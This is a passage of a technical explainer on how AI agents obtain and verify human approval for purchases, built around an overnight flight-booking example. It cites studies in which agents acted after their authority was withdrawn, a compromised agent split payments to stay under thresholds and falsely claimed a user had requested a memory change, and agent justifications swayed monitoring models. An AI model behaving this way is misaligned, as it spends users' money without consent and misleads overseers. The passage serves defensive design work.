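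CIBA has no error code for a notification that never arrived. A client that polls can't tell a lost notification from a sleeping user, because in both cases the request stays pending and then expires. The agent should therefore say "I got no answer", not "you ignored my request". Auth0 may return `access_denied` both when the user refuses and when the request expires, but the client can compare the time of the error with the request's lifetime. An error that arrives just as the lifetime runs out probably means the request expired.

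A client waiting for a callback has to track the request's expiry itself, which developers can overlook. In *error in FAPI-CIBA certification tests*, one developer reported a test that wrongly expected a callback when a request expired, and had at first read the specification the same way. A client built on that reading could keep waiting after the request had expired.

### Why automatic retries do harm

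An agent that opened a new five-minute request each time the last one expired would send 54 requests between 03:00 and 07:30. These might wake the user, or make the one request that is still open hard to find among 53 expired ones.

WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) advises developers not to retry expired requests automatically, because circumstances may have changed. The system that started the task should decide whether to ask again. WorkOS also treats a refusal as final unless the user restarts the task. It suggests a 60-to-120-second limit for urgent tasks, which is too short if the user is asleep.

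Repeating a polling call is harmless because it only checks an existing request, but sending a new request may not be, even after a network fault. If the server's first reply is lost, the client never receives the `auth_req_id`, but the phone may already show a prompt. A second request would then add another prompt, and the client could collect the result of only the second.

If the connection drops just after the travel program sends the order, Northwind may have sold the ticket without the program receiving the confirmation, and retrying could mean paying for a second ticket. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a refusal, which had no effect, from an uncertain outcome. After an uncertain outcome, the client has to look up the original order by its idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeat. The client must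 not send an equivalent new order, and the service rejects a used key even if the client has obtained a fresh approval.

### Saving the agent's place overnight

The travel program also has to keep its state while it waits. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a developer calls `interrupt()` where the agent should pause. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the framework then saves the agent's state under a thread ID and waits indefinitely. Code that supplies the same thread ID and an answer can resume the run. The developer has to add the 09:00 deadline, and also has to choose permanent storage because state held only in memory would be lost if the server restarted.

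LangGraph resumes from the start of the step that contains the interrupt, not from the line where it stopped. This simplified step therefore has a bug:

```
def buy_ticket(state):
    request = ask_for_approval(state)    # runs again at 07:30
    answer = interrupt(request)
    if answer == "approved":
        place_order(state)
```

When the answer arrives at 07:30, LangGraph runs `ask_for_approval` again, and the user gets a second prompt for a ticket they have just approved. The developer can avoid this by sending the request in an earlier step, whose result LangGraph has already saved. LangChain also recommends putting side effects such as this request in separate "tasks" and making them safe to repeat.

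The resuming code supplies the value passed to `interrupt()`, so that value isn't proof of approval either. LangGraph can check its format, but the travel program should collect the token itself before it places the order.

Faramesh stores the proposed action with its hash and later evaluates that stored action again without rerunning the AI model. This is safer for a purchase, because if the model composed the order again at 07:30, the new order might be for a different flight.

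### Checking again at 07:30

When the fare rises to EUR 455.00 at 06:00, the phone still shows EUR 412.00, because CIBA has no message for correcting or withdrawing a prompt. The user then approves a fare that is no longer available. Unless Northwind compares the approved details with the order, the program could buy at the higher price.

In Faramesh, an approval doesn't directly permit anything. Fatmi describes a function that takes the action, the policy and the current state, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". For the ticket, it could work like this:

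1. At 03:00 the agent proposes to buy at EUR 412.00. The policy requires approval, so the result is "defer".
2. At 07:30 the user approves, and Faramesh adds the approval to the state.
3. Faramesh evaluates the same action again. The state now contains an approval but also a fare of EUR 455.00, so the result is "deny".
4. The agent proposes to buy at EUR 455.00. This is a different action with a different hash, so it needs its own approval.

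The new request at step 4 isn't a harmful retry, because the price is new and the user is awake. Even a five-minute limit is probably long enough.

Step 3 works only if the policy mentions the fare and the stored fare is current. Fatmi recommends that the function make no network calls, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Another part of the system therefore has to fetch the fare first, and Northwind could change it again between that check and the order.

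### Making the check part of the purchase

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, closes that gap by moving the final check into the service that carries out the action. Under his "commit-time authorization", the service checks the authority and makes the change in one indivisible step. For the ticket, Northwind would have to confirm that:

- the user's approval is still in force
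- the facts behind it still hold, including the fare
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete
- the order is exactly the one the user approved
- nobody has cancelled the task

All of these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the user approves EUR 412.00, then approves EUR 455.00 after the fare rises, then withdraws the second approval. A careless check might find that one approval is still in force and another matches the current fare, and allow the ticket to be sold for EUR 455.00 even though the user has no live approval for that price.

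Current agent software often omits the final check. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, a coding agent, run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside world. He had five AI models edit records in a test system through LangChain, and changed the approval or the record while each edit was waiting. LangChain carried out all 28 edits that were no longer authorized. With the final check in place, the system refused all 28. Work could continue after a refusal. Four of the models always read the current record first, then made 19 properly approved edits and no unapproved ones.

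*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with files. One session's approved edit waited while another session saved a newer version of the file, and the old edit then overwrote the newer version. Checking the file's version just before writing blocked all 160 conflicting edits in a controlled test.

Telling the agent about a change helps. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority when it got no notice of the change, and one of 36 when it did. But a fare can change after the agent last looks at it, so Northwind still has to check.

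A single indivisible check is difficult because the authorization server holds the approval and Northwind holds the fare. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact action and the other service uses it up as it makes the change. The reservation has its own time limit. In a test with 16 simultaneous actions on different records, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99% finished within one second. A longer reservation is more reliable, but the purchase can still go through until the reservation expires, even if the user has withdrawn approval.

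The check can also be too strict. In the LangChain tests, changing a field the model had never read invalidated an approval. Northwind should refuse if the fare changes, but not if another passenger picks a seat.

Which design works best isn't settled. Shu's *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a design that also rechecks authority at the last step. Santos-Grueiro reports that Shu rebuilt Santos-Grueiro's system and found that 44.5% of the rebuilt version's commits were invalid, but replies that this version used a different policy and a different final service. Both designs still put the decisive check at the moment of action.

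### What each record proves

If the user disputes the ticket a week later, the records differ in who made them and what they cover:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | what the log's owner recorded | that the entry is true |
| Stored signed request | what the client asked for | what the user saw or answered |
| Token | that the authorization server granted access | the approved purchase, unless the token contains its details |
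| User's signature over the action | that the user's key signed this exact purchase | that the user read the screen, or that the purchase took place |
| Northwind's receipt | what Northwind says it sold, and when | that the user wanted it |

Log entries are easy to alter. Faramesh includes in each entry a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. But the log's owner could rewrite the whole chain unless someone else holds a copy of a recent hash.

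Fernandez and colleagues require the ID token to identify the request only in push mode, so with polling the token may show that the user authenticated but not which request they were answering. Auth0 returns a copy of the approved details, but if the client merely saves it, that copy is little more than a log entry.

A user's signature is the strongest evidence of what the user approved, but it doesn't record what happened next. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* adds a receipt from the service that carried out the action. The receipt links the approval and the idempotency key to the state before and after the change.

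If the program bought at EUR 455.00, the user's signature for EUR 412.00 and Northwind's receipt would together show that the purchase exceeded the approved price. If the fare lapsed and the user complains that the agent never asked, a signed request shows only that the client prepared one. The authorization server's records could show that it accepted the request and tried to notify the phone, but they might not show whether the notification appeared on the screen.

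## When can an agent act without asking each time?

The agent could lose the Northwind fare overnight only because it needs the user to answer at 03:00. If the user had signed a rule the evening before, such as "any refundable flight under EUR 450 this week", the agent could have bought the seat at once. Developers can also let users approve similar actions together, ask them only about risky ones, or have an AI model decide. Each option takes away some of the user's control over the individual purchase.

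### A limit signed in advance

AP2, the payment protocol in which the merchant signs its offer first, has a separate mode for absent users. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished purchase. AP2 describes steps that would look like this for the Northwind ticket:

1. In the evening, the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
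2. The trusted surface shows the conditions. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. Each includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use it.
3. At 03:00 the agent finds the seat, and Northwind signs a checkout for EUR 412.00.
4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's conditions.
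6. Northwind checks the purchase against the user's conditions and takes the order.

AP2 requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to carry out these checks. The payment conditions might read:

```
[
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 45000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "northwind", "name": "Northwind Air" } ] }
]
```

Developers have to be careful with the units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines this maximum in cents, but its short example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. It gives no unit for a total budget. If one company wrote a budget of 60,000 cents and another read it as euros, the agent could spend a hundred times too much.

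"Refundable" is harder to express. AP2's standard purchase conditions cover only the merchants and specific items, listed by identifier. The user would have to sign a list of acceptable flights, or the companies involved would have to define a new condition and a way to check it. If Northwind can't tell whether its offer meets the condition, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint` and require the user to approve the final purchase, which would leave the agent waiting for an answer at 03:00.

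AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandate lasts an hour, so a similar one signed at bedtime would expire before the agent found the fare. A week-long mandate would work but would give a compromised agent more time to misuse it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* therefore recommends letting users manage their active mandates and notifying them even when the agent acts alone.

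### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) expresses similar limits as a chain of signed credentials:

| Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of the payment credential | the user's identity and device key | about a year |
| The user's device | the conditions and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| The agent | the final purchase and payment | about 5 minutes |

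The agent sends the payment part to the card network and the checkout part to the merchant, and a shared hash links the two. In Mastercard's example, a user asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can enforce the price and the shop, but descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size only provide context. "Refundable" could easily become one of these descriptive fields.

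According to Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard developed the specification with Google and designed it to work with AP2, and merchants can use the record to decide whether they need further confirmation. The specification is still a draft, and Mastercard does not claim that it satisfies PSD2, so the user's bank might still ask for its own approval.

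Even a perfectly enforced limit doesn't show that the user wants a particular ticket. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that in this mode of AP2 the user signs before the cart exists. The agent could pass every check and still buy a EUR 449 flight with two changes and a night in an airport.

### Adding up the purchases

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, warns that a series of valid payments can exceed what the user meant to spend. AP2's budget condition addresses this by adding each new amount to the amounts the agent has already spent:

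```
new payment + earlier payments <= budget
```

With a budget of EUR 600 for the trip, the result would be:

| Purchase | Price | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | EUR 412 | EUR 412 | allowed |
| Hotel | EUR 150 | EUR 562 | allowed |
| Airport transfer | EUR 60 | EUR 622 | refused |

Some part of the system has to store that running total. When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's sample software without a stored total, two payments that were each below the budget both passed. *AIP* (2026), a design for agents that delegate tasks to each other, avoids the problem by defining its budget as a ceiling for each token, so the software running the agents has to enforce any overall limit.

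A total budget is harder to enforce when several agents spend at once. If two agents both see EUR 188 left and each pays EUR 150, together they exceed the budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the difficulty as keeping a decision valid from the check until the payment takes effect. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. It suggests using ordinary code to guard the agent's signing key, since the AI model might not follow the rule.

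A lost reply can also make the agent overspend. Suppose the agent orders the flight, gets no reply, and returns the EUR 412 to the budget. It then buys another flight, and the first order goes through after all. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends keeping the money reserved until the outcome is certain. The agent may then miss a second fare it could have afforded, but the user won't pay for two tickets.

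Some purchases carry risks that a budget doesn't limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only cloud server. The payment is correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential, which a refund wouldn't necessarily destroy. They propose holding back whatever the agent buys until separate software has checked what it allows the agent to do.

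### "Allow similar"

A user can create a rule while approving an action, instead of writing it in advance. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, the user can tick "allow similar" on the approval screen. The gateway then writes a permission, called a grant, and the user's passkey signs it together with the approval.

The grant lets the agent vary only an amount, up to a cap, and free text of limited length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can't change. The grant also expires, limits the number of uses and total spending, and works only for one tool in one session. This suits sending a weekly report to the same manager much better than booking flights, whose dates change every time.

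The gateway's default policy also requires a new approval once a user's actions reach 200 dollars in total or five in number within ten minutes. A grant can't override this, so the user would still have to approve the EUR 412 ticket.

Kodathala and colleagues tested grants with an agent that tried to reuse one for a different recipient. The approvers were programs, with 20 trials in each setting:

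| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded without a grant | With a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but can miss a change | 20% | 0% |
| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, the altered request appeared as an ordinary approval screen, and the attentive approver sometimes missed the new recipient. The careless approver did worse with grants because carelessly approving a grant also approves its later uses. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few trials, but the results suggest that "allow similar" should never be the preselected choice.

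Grants also help only if actions repeat. In a separate simulation based on AgentDojo, they made no difference because no user task repeated a similar action.

### Asking only when the risk is high

A risk rule determines which actions need the user's approval. It might require approval for new payees, large amounts and actions that can't be undone, and allow everything else. The user gets fewer requests and can give each one more attention, but never sees an attack that the rule classifies as harmless.

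Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks, in which each request made the approver more likely to accept the next one:

| When the agent asks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Always | 35% |
| Never | 62% |
| For amounts and new payees | 31% |

The selective rule did slightly better than asking every time. Of its 31% failure rate, 25 percentage points came from actions it allowed without asking, and the simulated approver was responsible for the other six.

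These results don't show that selective asking is safer for real people. Kodathala and colleagues assumed a rate at which the approver tired, and the ranking of the policies changed when they varied it. If real users stay alert longer than they assumed, asking every time could easily be safer.

An attacker can also try to stay below the rule's threshold. In another test, a compromised agent split one large payment into small ones, which succeeded every time unless the rule also limited the total. That limit always stopped the attack. The agent also falsely claimed that the user had asked for a change to its memory. The policy allowed user-requested memory changes without approval, so this attack worked against every design tested. The rule should therefore rely on facts that the agent can't invent, such as the bank's list of earlier payees.

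### A model that answers for the user

Some coding agents, including Claude Code by default, now send most permission requests to an AI model instead of the user. A model can answer at 03:00, and fatigue doesn't affect its decisions after 50 prompts. Kodathala and colleagues paid only $8.48 for more than 6,000 decisions by language models, well under a cent each. The models were fairly consistent when they judged the same request again, and they caught nearly all attacks when they could see the real action. For routine requests, such as a coding agent's hundredth test run, a model's review is probably better than a bored developer's.

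But the model's approval isn't the user's consent. The model can compare the Northwind ticket with the instruction "find me something cheap", but it can't determine whether the user would rather take the train than pay EUR 412. If the user later disputes the purchase, the only approval on record will be the model's, which doesn't count as human approval under Microsoft's ADR 0030.

Kodathala and colleagues cite a study in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. Their own tests produced 33 unusable answers, for example because a content filter blocked the reply. The agent has to treat an unusable answer like a user's silence and not act.

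An automated approver therefore makes most sense inside limits the user has already set. It can refuse a suspicious action or pass it on to the user, but it shouldn't be able to raise the EUR 450 ceiling.

### Sorting ten actions

The table applies three tests to ten invented actions: whether the user can undo the action, what it costs, and whether it involves somebody or something new. The last column is a judgement, not a result from the studies above.

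| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost | New? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for fares | nothing to undo | none | no | act |
| Put a free hold on a seat | yes | none | no | act, with a limit on the number of holds |
| Run a project's tests in an isolated environment | yes | very low | no | let a model check |
| Reorder paper from the usual shop | usually | EUR 18 | no | advance limit with a monthly budget |
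| Email the weekly report to the same manager | no | none | no | "allow similar" |
| Buy a refundable flight | yes, before the deadline | EUR 412 | no | advance limit, then notify the user |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | no | EUR 412 | no | ask |
| Rent a server from a new supplier | partly | EUR 20 | yes | ask, and check what access it brings |
| Pay a deposit to an unfamiliar account | hardly | EUR 90 | yes | ask, and show the payee clearly |
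| Delete the only copy of a folder | no | possibly high | no | ask |

Ranking these actions by price alone would put their risks in the wrong order. The refundable flight costs far more than the deposit, but the user can get that money back, while a fraudster who receives the EUR 90 deposit is unlikely to return it. Deleting the folder costs nothing at the time but could do the most harm.

The two flights differ only in whether the ticket is refundable. If Northwind's signed offer doesn't state this in a form that software can check, the agent should treat the ticket as non-refundable and ask the user, even though it might lose the fare while they sleep.
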